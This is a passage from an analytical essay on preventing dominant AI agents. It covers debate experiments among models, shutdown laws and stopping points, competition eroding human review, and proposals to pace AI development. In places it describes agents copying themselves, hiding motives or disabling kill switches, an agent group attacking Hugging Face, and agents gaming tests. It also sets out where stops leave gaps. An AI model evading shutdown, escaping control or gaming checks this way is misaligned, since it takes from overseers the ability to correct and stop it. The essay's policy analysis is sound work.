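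Ownership matters as well. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think that AI is unlikely to develop its own ambitions to harm people and that the most plausible danger is people misusing it. If they are right, five agents with different aims offer little protection when one malicious owner can give them all new instructions. Protection would depend instead on the number of independent owners, which fits Brin's first condition.

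### The experiment

The researchers had language models debate ten ethical questions to see whether misaligned agents could keep each other in balance. The questions included whether to ban factory farming, whether to restrict free speech to fight misinformation, and how to stop the exploitation of nature even if that meant radically changing civilisation. They ran the debates with a group of proprietary models and with a group of open models, which anyone can download and modify. A debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes or once the models were repeating themselves. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments in total.

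The proprietary group included ChatGPT, Grok-2, Gemini, LLaMA and Mistral, all now several generations old. A human expert in AI ethics joined as a provocateur, arguing, for example, for extreme versions of utilitarianism and questioning whether human life has intrinsic value. The models could see that these comments came from a human.

The open group included versions of Qwen, Phi and StarCoder. Two open models acted as its provocateurs. The researchers told Mistral-OpenOrca to be aggressive and contrarian, and TinyLlama to propose extreme solutions, such as AI-run government to enforce ecological balance.

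They measured changes of opinion with an opinion stability index (OSI), calculated for each comment after an agent's first:

OSI = 0.4 × meaning + 0.3 × complexity + 0.3 × tone

The meaning score is high when a comment is similar in content to the recent conversation. The complexity and tone scores are high when it is about as complex, and as positive or negative, as the agent's previous one. The researchers counted a drop below a threshold set for each debate as a change of opinion. They attributed the change to a provocateur if its timing and content fitted what the provocateur had recently written.

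The open models changed their opinions much more often than the proprietary ones, and the provocateurs influenced most of them across a wide range of topics. The human had only occasional effects on the proprietary models. The researchers also grouped comments by meaning and counted the distinct clusters in each debate. The proprietary models peaked at about 5 clusters, while the open models reached more than 12. In the journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) take this as evidence that open models form a more resilient ecosystem, because they are less likely to converge on one harmful view.

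The comparison is flawed because the open models faced two AI provocateurs and the proprietary ones faced a single human. The researchers acknowledge that the second provocateur probably explains some of the extra variety. The two groups also overlap, since the proprietary one included LLaMA, whose weights Meta lets people download, and the open one included the related CodeLlama.

The index is also a rough guide to opinions, because more than half of its weight goes to complexity and tone. Suppose an agent repeats its earlier view in a short, irritable comment that scores 0.9 for meaning but 0.4 for both complexity and tone. Its OSI is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.60, which would count as a change of mind in a debate with a threshold of 0.65. An agent could also lose points by keeping its position while everyone else changed theirs. The researchers checked the measurements against a sample of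 the debates, without outside raters.

Even with better measurements, the experiment would reveal little about dominance. Its design includes resources, cooperative tasks and potential for conflict, but the published results cover only the debates. In those debates, no agent could earn money, acquire computing power or shut another one out, and losing an argument about euthanasia did not deprive an agent of anything it needed to operate.

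The debates do provide evidence about influence, one of the three ways an agent can get ahead, and the result is somewhat worrying. Two provocateurs swayed most of the other agents, and some models, notably Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with them. One could describe that as a diverse ecosystem, or as two agents gaining influence over the rest. The group was most open to influence from the provocateurs, the agents people would least want to lead it, since they also produced more comments that the researchers classed as very risky or harmful to humans.

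King's College London draws a different lesson in its account. It agrees that the commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but says the same rigidity would make them harder to correct if they were already behaving harmfully. This may be true, but the experiment didn't test it. The influence scores measured only the provocateurs' effect on other agents, not whether well-behaved agents could persuade a harmful one to change.

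Rivals' influence on an agent would probably not be mainly good. An agent that friendly rivals can easily correct is probably also easy for hostile rivals to corrupt. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, found that AI agents are typically much more sensitive than people to how a choice is presented, which can lead them to better or worse decisions. The best reasoning models were less affected, but at a substantial extra cost.

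### The best reply

The case for rivalry would still be respectable without the impossibility proof and the debate experiment. Its defenders need only claim that several imperfect agents watching each other are safer than one imperfect agent that people can't keep up with.

The five-agent example gives this some support. Suppose any three of the agents can restrain the other two. People are then in serious trouble only if at least three are harmful, which has a probability of about 0.009 if the agents are independent. The risk with a single agent is 0.1, about twelve times as high. Even with the 2% chance of a shared flaw, the risk with five agents is 0.025, a quarter of the single-agent risk, so rivals can be useful without being perfectly independent.

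Rivals can check the strongest agent only if they are strong enough together. If one agent can overpower the other four combined, the chance of being stuck with a harmful leader is again 0.1, the chance that this agent is harmful. Rivalry is therefore much better at preventing dominance than at ending it, and something must keep the agents roughly equal. Competition may not do that by itself. In the simulated market run by Zheng and colleagues, two of the twenty shopkeepers took more than half the profits. The agents must also be willing to act against each other rather than protect one another.

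Defenders can add that people would have a part to play, because they control data centres, bank accounts and legal permissions. People could support an agent by giving it more computing power or moving business to it. In the growth model from the first section, support that raised the growth rate of the leader's rivals by 5 percentage points would cancel a 5-point advantage as well as a levy would. It would do so without directly punishing the leader, although somebody would have to pay for it.

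But people would have to choose the right ally, and the ally would have to stay on their side. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law puts people and misaligned AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. An agent in that position might help people bring down a rival and then turn on them, especially if their support had made it the new leader. People would be safer backing such an ally if they could withdraw the computing power and permissions they had given it, and shut it down if necessary.

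## The case for a legal and technical power to stop any agent

Market rules and rival agents can both fail, so some people also want a standing power to halt any agent, however strong, as a last resort. To use this power, an overseer would only need control over something the agent can't act without, such as its accounts or servers. The overseer wouldn't have to work out the right levy or pick a trustworthy ally.

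Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced a shutdown bill in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. In his office's press release, one supporter points out that no law guarantees that the biggest AI developers can shut down their own systems. Another supporter expects developers who can stop their agents to release them faster and sell them for higher-stakes work.

The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, makes a much more detailed case. He dislikes the phrase "kill switch" because it suggests that engineers can solve the problem by building a reliable button. People also have to settle who may press it, on what grounds, and what happens afterwards.

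### Four questions and four machines

Perez breaks any power to stop something into four questions:

- What can people interrupt, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who may order the interruption, and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify it?
- Whose knowledge counts when people judge that evidence?

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. The red button works at once, anyone may press it, and a bystander can see the danger without training. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about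 two minutes.

A chemical plant is harder to stop safely because it holds heat, pressure and reactive material, which a sudden loss of power could release all at once. Trained operators therefore shut it down in a fixed order, helped by automatic systems that respond when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The operators still have to interpret the alarms correctly. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control room staff misread several, and a toxic release killed four workers. California's refinery rules now let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

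On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it. Under an 1898 London rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rails. A driver who set one off had to stop, and had to treat silence afterwards as another danger signal. On modern trains, passengers, drivers and controllers share the job of stopping safely, and each knows only part of what is going on. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled London Underground carriage pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so, and they saw little or no response. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

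Stopping an AI agent combines several difficulties. An abrupt halt may leave work half finished, and halting one part of a system may leave the rest running. The developer, the company using the agent and the firm that owns the servers can each stop only part of the system. The company that profits from the agent holds most of the evidence. Unlike simpler machines, an agent may also act to prevent the stop.

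### Full halts, lost permissions and hardware cuts

To send an email, a language model has to produce a request, which an ordinary program with access to an email account then carries out. Perez thinks this is the best place to intervene, because an overseer can close the account or cancel the password without the agent's cooperation.

A full halt revokes the agent's identity and all its authorisations, or shuts down the software. A narrower stop removes particular permissions or tools, and may often be enough for a dominant agent. For example, an overseer could stop the agent from renting more computing power or hiring other agents, but still let it finish the orders its customers have paid for.

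An overseer could also stop an agent by disabling the chips it runs on. Perez cites proposals for processors with a security module that needs a regularly renewed licence key, or with software that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. If nobody renews the key or authorisation, the chip stops working. This might stop an agent that has changed its name or copied itself, provided the overseer knows which chips it is using. It would also stop everything else on those chips, and older chips without the feature would keep running.

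Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt a running agent:

| Place | What a stop there achieves | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Instructions already sent | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | It may retry or find another tool | Company using the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | The program stops | Someone can restart it elsewhere | Company using the agent, or a cloud operator |
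| The servers running the model | The model stops answering | The program, with requests already under way | Model provider |
| Computing hardware | No access to processors | Chips already bought, since export controls cover acquisition only | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | The equipment goes off | Effects elsewhere, and possibly damaged records | Utility or data centre |

None of these stops can recall a message or reverse a payment. Perez adds that the OpenAI incident exposed a seventh place to apply a stop, the shared software store that the agents used to exchange messages. Closing that channel could have split up the group without halting any agent. This kind of stop would be especially useful against a coalition, but no law he surveyed provides for it.

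### What has stopped harmful AI so far

Perez studied how often people stop harmful AI in practice, using 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify every incident separately, and then resolved their disagreements under a written procedure. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

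That figure depends partly on a strict definition of a stop. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm had already been done.

Institutions stopped the system in most of the other 241 incidents. Companies and other private organisations halted systems in 76 cases, government agencies in 58 and courts in 41, while platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34. Automatic cutoffs inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, account for only 32.

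Perez then asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. He found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 cases somebody could have used an existing stop and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, and what was missing varied with the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Cases | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing |
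|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Societal | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Economic | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Physical | 64 | 20% | 80% |

One legal gap concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers and journalists documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 exposed a technical gap, because the car's cameras did not distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky and so no automatic system could intervene.

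Technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 cases involving autonomous systems. This result bears most directly on AI agents, but it is also one of the weakest, because 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. We can't infer much from a car's missing brake about whether a marketplace can close a trading agent's account.

The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but they agreed in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The database is another source of bias, because a stop that quietly prevents harm is unlikely to make the news.

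The finding that law is the main gap depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms. He counted them as legal gaps, although he accepts that reliably screening such material in advance isn't technically feasible. If every informational legal gap were counted as technical instead, which is an extreme assumption, the legal share of all 632 cases would fall from 80% to 43%. The low number of stops is better supported than the explanation for it.

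### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Thirteen of the forty are similar US state laws on companion chatbots. Counting those as one would still make it only seven out of 28. Only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, cover AI systems that are already running. The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly concern delaying a model's development or release, and none provides for halting a model already in use.

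Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Their makers must let a human overseer interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify what evidence justifies pressing the button, and it gives no public authority power over the button. A company using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Regulators can take systems off the market, and the European Commission can require the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. A maker that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An agent that only buys and sells ordinary goods may not count as high-risk.

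Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require a suspension. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless the operator has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because no dedicated institution supports it. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, and its government has rejected a kill-switch amendment.

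The United States has no federal law that lets an official halt a running AI system. When the government forced Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026, it had to use export controls. In September, the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as safety audits. According to Perez, it contains nothing about halting a system.

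Lieu's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would change this by requiring developers above set thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after specified incidents. The developer would also have to preserve the model and its activity records, which no other proposal in Perez's survey requires. But the bill doesn't cover servers, chips or power supplies, or specify the order in which to take the measures.

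The bill is still far from becoming law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that it remained in committee. Lieu, now in the House Democratic leadership, wanted it passed before the new Congress meets in January; otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but Associated Press notes that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) covers two related bills, the FRONTIER AI Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act. The second would require developers to report safety incidents, which could give officials some of the evidence they would need to order a stop.

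In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. In September 2026, he signed an executive order on AI oversight. The order asked officials and outside experts to recommend changes to state law by 16 November but did not require a kill switch, CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

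The Governor of California announced their recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These include a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

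Almost all of these powers depend on an incident or a risk of harm. An agent that gained 60% of a market through lawful trading would probably trigger none of them, even if every other agent had to accept its terms. An authority meant to stop dominant agents would need its own trigger, such as a share of computing power or trade, and none of the current proposals has one.

Private companies can act sooner, but their right to do so isn't always clear. LinkedIn blocked the company hiQ from copying its users' profiles, and hiQ won a court order against the block. The dispute lasted more than five years before LinkedIn prevailed. Perez expects cases like this one to be the starting point for arguments over whether a service may block an AI agent.

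### Copies, and the cost of stopping

The simplest objection to a kill switch is that the agent may be running somewhere the switch can't reach. Semafor points out that a capable model could copy itself across the internet, hide its motives or disable the switch. People can spread copies too. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, switching off the developer's servers won't stop an agent running on someone else's.

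Deletion orders have the same weakness. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum destroy face-recognition models built from pictures it had used without proper consent. The Commission relied on a sworn statement that the company had complied, since outsiders can't easily confirm that no copy of a model survives.

Stopping an agent can also cause damage, and the damage grows as the agent becomes more dominant. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions the worry that a shutdown order could disrupt businesses that depend on a model. During a halt, other agents can probably cover for one that handles 2% of a city's food deliveries, but probably not for one that handles 60%. Officials will hesitate to stop the larger agent, even though it may be the one people most need to be able to stop.

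Perez gives two examples of the damage a shutdown can cause. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. In 2013 a driver parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic with too few hand brakes applied. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut down its engine, as railway instructions directed. This cut the supply to the air brakes, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Halting an agent that controls a hospital's refrigeration could cause harm in a similar way if the halt left the cooling off.

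These examples are a better argument for planning a stop in advance than for having no stop. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let planes already in the air land first, and they later allowed the fleet to return only after specified repairs. AI laws include very little on how to wind down a system safely or when to let it restart, although California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

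### Several independent stopping points

Perez would address the problem of copies by having more than one way to stop an agent. He wants a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each place where someone could halt it, and a public emergency power over infrastructure such as servers and chips. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence. Because a stop may still fail or come too late, he also wants backup channels and ways to contain and repair the damage, including fallbacks that don't depend on AI.

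Giving each company several ways to stop an agent could make it much more likely that the agent is stopped everywhere. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent runs at five companies, and each has one way to stop it, which fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of stopping the agent everywhere is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each company instead has three independent ways to stop it, any one of which is enough, all three fail together only 0.8% of the time, and the chance of stopping the agent everywhere rises to 0.992⁵, or about 96%.

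This works only if the stopping points are independent in practice. If all fifteen depend on the same alarm, and that alarm misses one emergency in ten, the chance of success drops to about 86%, and adding more switches cannot raise it above 90%. A stop also fails if the agent has a sixth host that nobody knows about.

Somebody also has to coordinate the stops. Perez points out that a single authority would need a way to contact every site, a sensible order for the stops and a way to check that each one had worked. Splitting the job between agencies, with one for developers and another for computing providers, would make coordination even harder.

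More switches also mean more mistaken stops. If each switch has a 1% chance of being triggered by mistake in a given year, five switches produce at least one false stop in about 5% of years, and fifteen do so in about 14%. Rivals might trigger some false stops on purpose. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

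One way to limit this risk is to require more authority for actions that would do more damage if mistaken, much as California's refinery rules do. Many people could report a problem, and any marketplace or cloud provider could briefly freeze an agent's new purchases after checking who had asked. A full halt would require stronger evidence and an order from a named official, who would also have to decide when the agent could start again.

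## The case that competition removes human oversight, so limits must come first

A power to stop agents is of little use if nobody supervises them closely enough to know when to use it, or if everyone depends on the agent that needs stopping. Some writers expect competition to cause both problems. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human review costs time and money.
2. Firms that review less can work faster or charge less, so they win business.
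3. Their rivals cut back on review to keep up, or they shrink.
4. Customers and governments come to depend on the winners, and restoring the checks becomes very costly.

Competition can remove human oversight even if no agent seeks power and nobody decides that oversight should end. If this argument is right, people need to set limits before any agent becomes dominant.

### The selection argument

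*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes an early version of this case. Natural selection can act on any population that meets three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, each generation resembles the one before, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three because firms give them different goals and restrictions, developers build new agents from old ones, and some agents sell better than others.

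Hendrycks illustrates the loss of oversight with a hypothetical story. At first, people check an agent's work carefully. After months or years without finding anything to correct, they stop checking. A firm whose agent has followed detailed advertising briefs for a year just tells it to come up with the next campaign. For open-ended jobs like this, firms give agents bank accounts, control over other agents and the power to hire and fire.

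Competitive pressure also favors agents with looser restrictions, because an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it. People will switch off agents that are easy to remove more often than agents built into a firm's daily work, so agents that are hard to remove will become more common even if no agent wants to survive.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads. If *z* measures the trait and *w* is the factor by which each variant grows in one period, the change in the average of *z* is

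Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term is positive when variants with more of the trait grow faster. The second covers changes within a variant, such as a firm dropping its reviewers.

Suppose firms that review their agents' work have half the trade in a market and grow by 10% a month, while the rest grow by 15%. The covariance between review and growth is −0.0125. Dividing this by the average growth factor of 1.125 shows that the reviewing firms lose about 1.1 percentage points of market share in the first month. They have 37% after a year and 17% after three, although no firm has changed its policy. If firms copying their rivals also stop reviewing 2% of the reviewed trade each month, the reviewed share is 28% after one year.

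This is a good reason to act early. At the start, firms that together have half the trade would lose nothing from a law requiring review, and might well support it. Three years later, the firms in that position would have only about a sixth of the trade.

But Lewontin's conditions don't determine which traits will spread. If reviewed agents won more business, review would spread according to the same equation. Review can pay for itself while agents are unreliable. Suppose an agent makes a $2,000 mistake in one job out of 200, an average loss of $10 a job. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes saves $8 a job, so it is worth paying $5 a job for review. If the agent improves and makes that mistake only once in 2,000 jobs, the reviewer saves 80 cents a job and still costs $5. Competition is therefore most likely to remove review once agents have become reliable.

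Hendrycks also cites the history of chess programs as evidence. IBM's Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors taught themselves and played better, but people understood them less well. This shows that developers have been willing to give up some control for performance when building systems, but it doesn't show how closely firms supervise those systems.

One of his other examples suggests that dominance can end without intervention. Microsoft made its Internet Explorer browser hard to remove, and some websites required it, but people abandoned it once it became slow and insecure. An agent that runs a company's payroll or a city's deliveries would be much harder to abandon than a browser.

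### How institutions come to depend on the winners

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain why that dependence might be hard to reverse. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they can't function without human work. About 60% of US economic output has gone to workers for over a century, which gives people money to spend on what they want. Governments need their taxes, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI takes over the work, people lose this influence even if every agent follows its instructions.

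Proponents of this view expect firms with strict human oversight to be at a serious competitive disadvantage. Existing rules add to the disadvantage, because employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, while few equivalent costs apply to AI systems. They also expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will take, so fewer people will be able to check the AI's work later.

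The best comparison in this argument is with states that get most of their revenue from oil. Such states need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Similarly, a government that got a third of its revenue from one company's agents would hesitate to halt them, even if the law allowed it. Taxing AI profits to support people who had lost their jobs could make this worse, because those people would depend on the government, which would no longer need their taxes.

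Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, which fits the view that institutions have to be in place first.

Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible mechanisms for a general loss of human influence, but they have not measured such a loss. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. That assumption has held up well so far. More troubling, Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for a remedy. They would start by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised.

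### Why the remaining reviewers catch less

Firms that keep human reviewers may still lose much of the benefit of human review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. The position paper draws on decades of automation research and on newer studies of AI.

Agents keep asking their users for permission, and users eventually stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans and records of their actions faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes automatic tests.

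People who no longer do a task themselves also get worse at judging it, and newcomers may never learn it properly. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation, because the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' approval, and tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. Training on those approvals would produce more such plans, making problems even harder to notice. Nobody has shown the whole loop occurring in deployed agents. The evidence that people over-rely on automated systems is much stronger than the evidence for lasting mental effects, which includes self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI.

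Reviewer fatigue gives firms a commercial reason to drop their reviewers. If the reviewer in the earlier example is tired and catches only 30% of mistakes instead of 80%, the saving falls from $8 a job to $3, less than the $5 the review costs.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, enforcing breaks, and making people regularly do the task without AI. These measures are sensible, but most take time, so a firm that adopts them when its competitors don't falls further behind. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

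### Why personal AI representatives may not restore the balance

People might keep up by having their own AI representatives. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing them, but in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit thinks they would help only slightly, because companies and states would have them too.

He imagines that people now hold 60% of the world's power to act, while companies and states hold 20% each. If representatives make people twice as effective, but make companies and states five times as effective because companies and states can pay for more computing power, the proportions become 120 to 100 to 100. People's share falls to 37.5%, even though each person can do more than before.

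Kulveit expects such a gap because everyone currently relies on human brains, and AI would change that. A person who sues a large company faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are still people and can be outwitted. A cheap model would probably lose to the company's most expensive one. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, the stronger model got better prices, though only by a few dollars an item.

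Giving everyone equally good models wouldn't fully solve the problem. A company's agents can share information and pursue one plan, while millions of personal agents would have to reconcile their users' different aims. Kulveit concludes that people also need a state committed to empowering its citizens. But *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to expect states to become less responsive to their citizens too, so people would have to secure that commitment while the state still needed them.

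### The proposals to pace development

A check that firms gain by dropping is likely to last only if it binds their competitors too. AI developers face the same problem. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one lab would only change who leads. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each lab commit to a speed limit, with an exception if keeping to it would put the lab behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race, labs could invoke that exception most of the time.

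In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later if necessary. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

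By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown to begin. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

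His plan has three parts, and progress on them has been uneven:

- **Outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's.** Anthropic has begun working with them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.
- **Common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries.** The White House accord from September commits its signatories to meet regularly and develop standards, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes nothing in it that limits speed. Labs that agree among themselves to slow down may also run into antitrust law, the subject of Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).
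- **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The United States has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block unsafe models. After a large advance, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor.

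Anthropic has started with weaker versions of such limits on itself. It is trying out a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

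Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay, and that the company released two new models on 9 November anyway. This is a fair criticism of a voluntary delay, and evaluators inside the company would answer it only if they could publish their findings. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says there is no chance of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one.

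Binding limits take effect slowly even where legislators have passed them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, including the stop-button requirement, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### What might preserve oversight without a slowdown

Liability can make review profitable again. In the earlier example, an alert reviewer saves the firm $8 a job only if the firm bears the whole cost of its mistakes. If three-quarters of the damage falls on other people, the firm saves $2 and has no reason to pay $5 for review. A court can restore the incentive by making the firm pay for all the damage. An insurer could create the same incentive before any accident by charging $10 a job for unreviewed work and $2 for reviewed work. The Japanese news site Mynavi News (2026) reports that Amodei wants firms to remain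 liable for carelessness even if they follow AI regulations.

Liability works best for harms that courts can trace and firms can afford. Anthropic's stock market listing in November, the largest in history, raised $81.3 billion, which would not cover the damage from the kind of attack Amodei fears. No one can sue an agent's owner merely because a city has come to depend on the agent. Even with full liability, a firm whose agent rarely errs would save money by dropping human review, and its insurance premiums would not reflect the public's loss of an experienced overseer.

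Reputation can also help. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. Customers may not push firms toward safety. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people trusted flattering models more than less flattering ones. Good reviewers also often cause delays, and safety certificates would help only with customers who care about safety.

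Another reply is that competition will remove oversight slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. If so, the growth gap in the market example is too large. With a gap of half a percentage point a month instead of five points, firms that review would still have about 49% of the trade after a year, and legislators would have much more time.

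Adoption is probably slow in hospitals and government departments, but some firms adopt AI very quickly. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026. New firms can also build around agents from the start, without retraining anyone. One agent could therefore take over a particular market quickly even if the economy as a whole adopts AI slowly.

Finally, pacing does little about agents that are already running. While a waiting period delays Anthropic's next model, its customers can keep adding agents that run on current ones, and a company could still dominate a market with a hundred thousand copies. Preventing that would take limits on deployment, such as requiring every firm in a market to have a person approve its agents' largest purchases.

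## Does competition restrain the strongest agents?

The cases for rivalry and for early limits depend on opposite answers to this question. Economists have studied parts of it: whether market prices discourage agents from misusing their owners' resources, whether supposed rivals compete, and how much a stronger agent gains from a weaker one.

### How prices discourage misbehaviour

The most relevant model comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, describes an economy where firms hand their computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to something its owner doesn't want, such as making software pass tests without working properly. It chooses *b* to maximise

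m × profit + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

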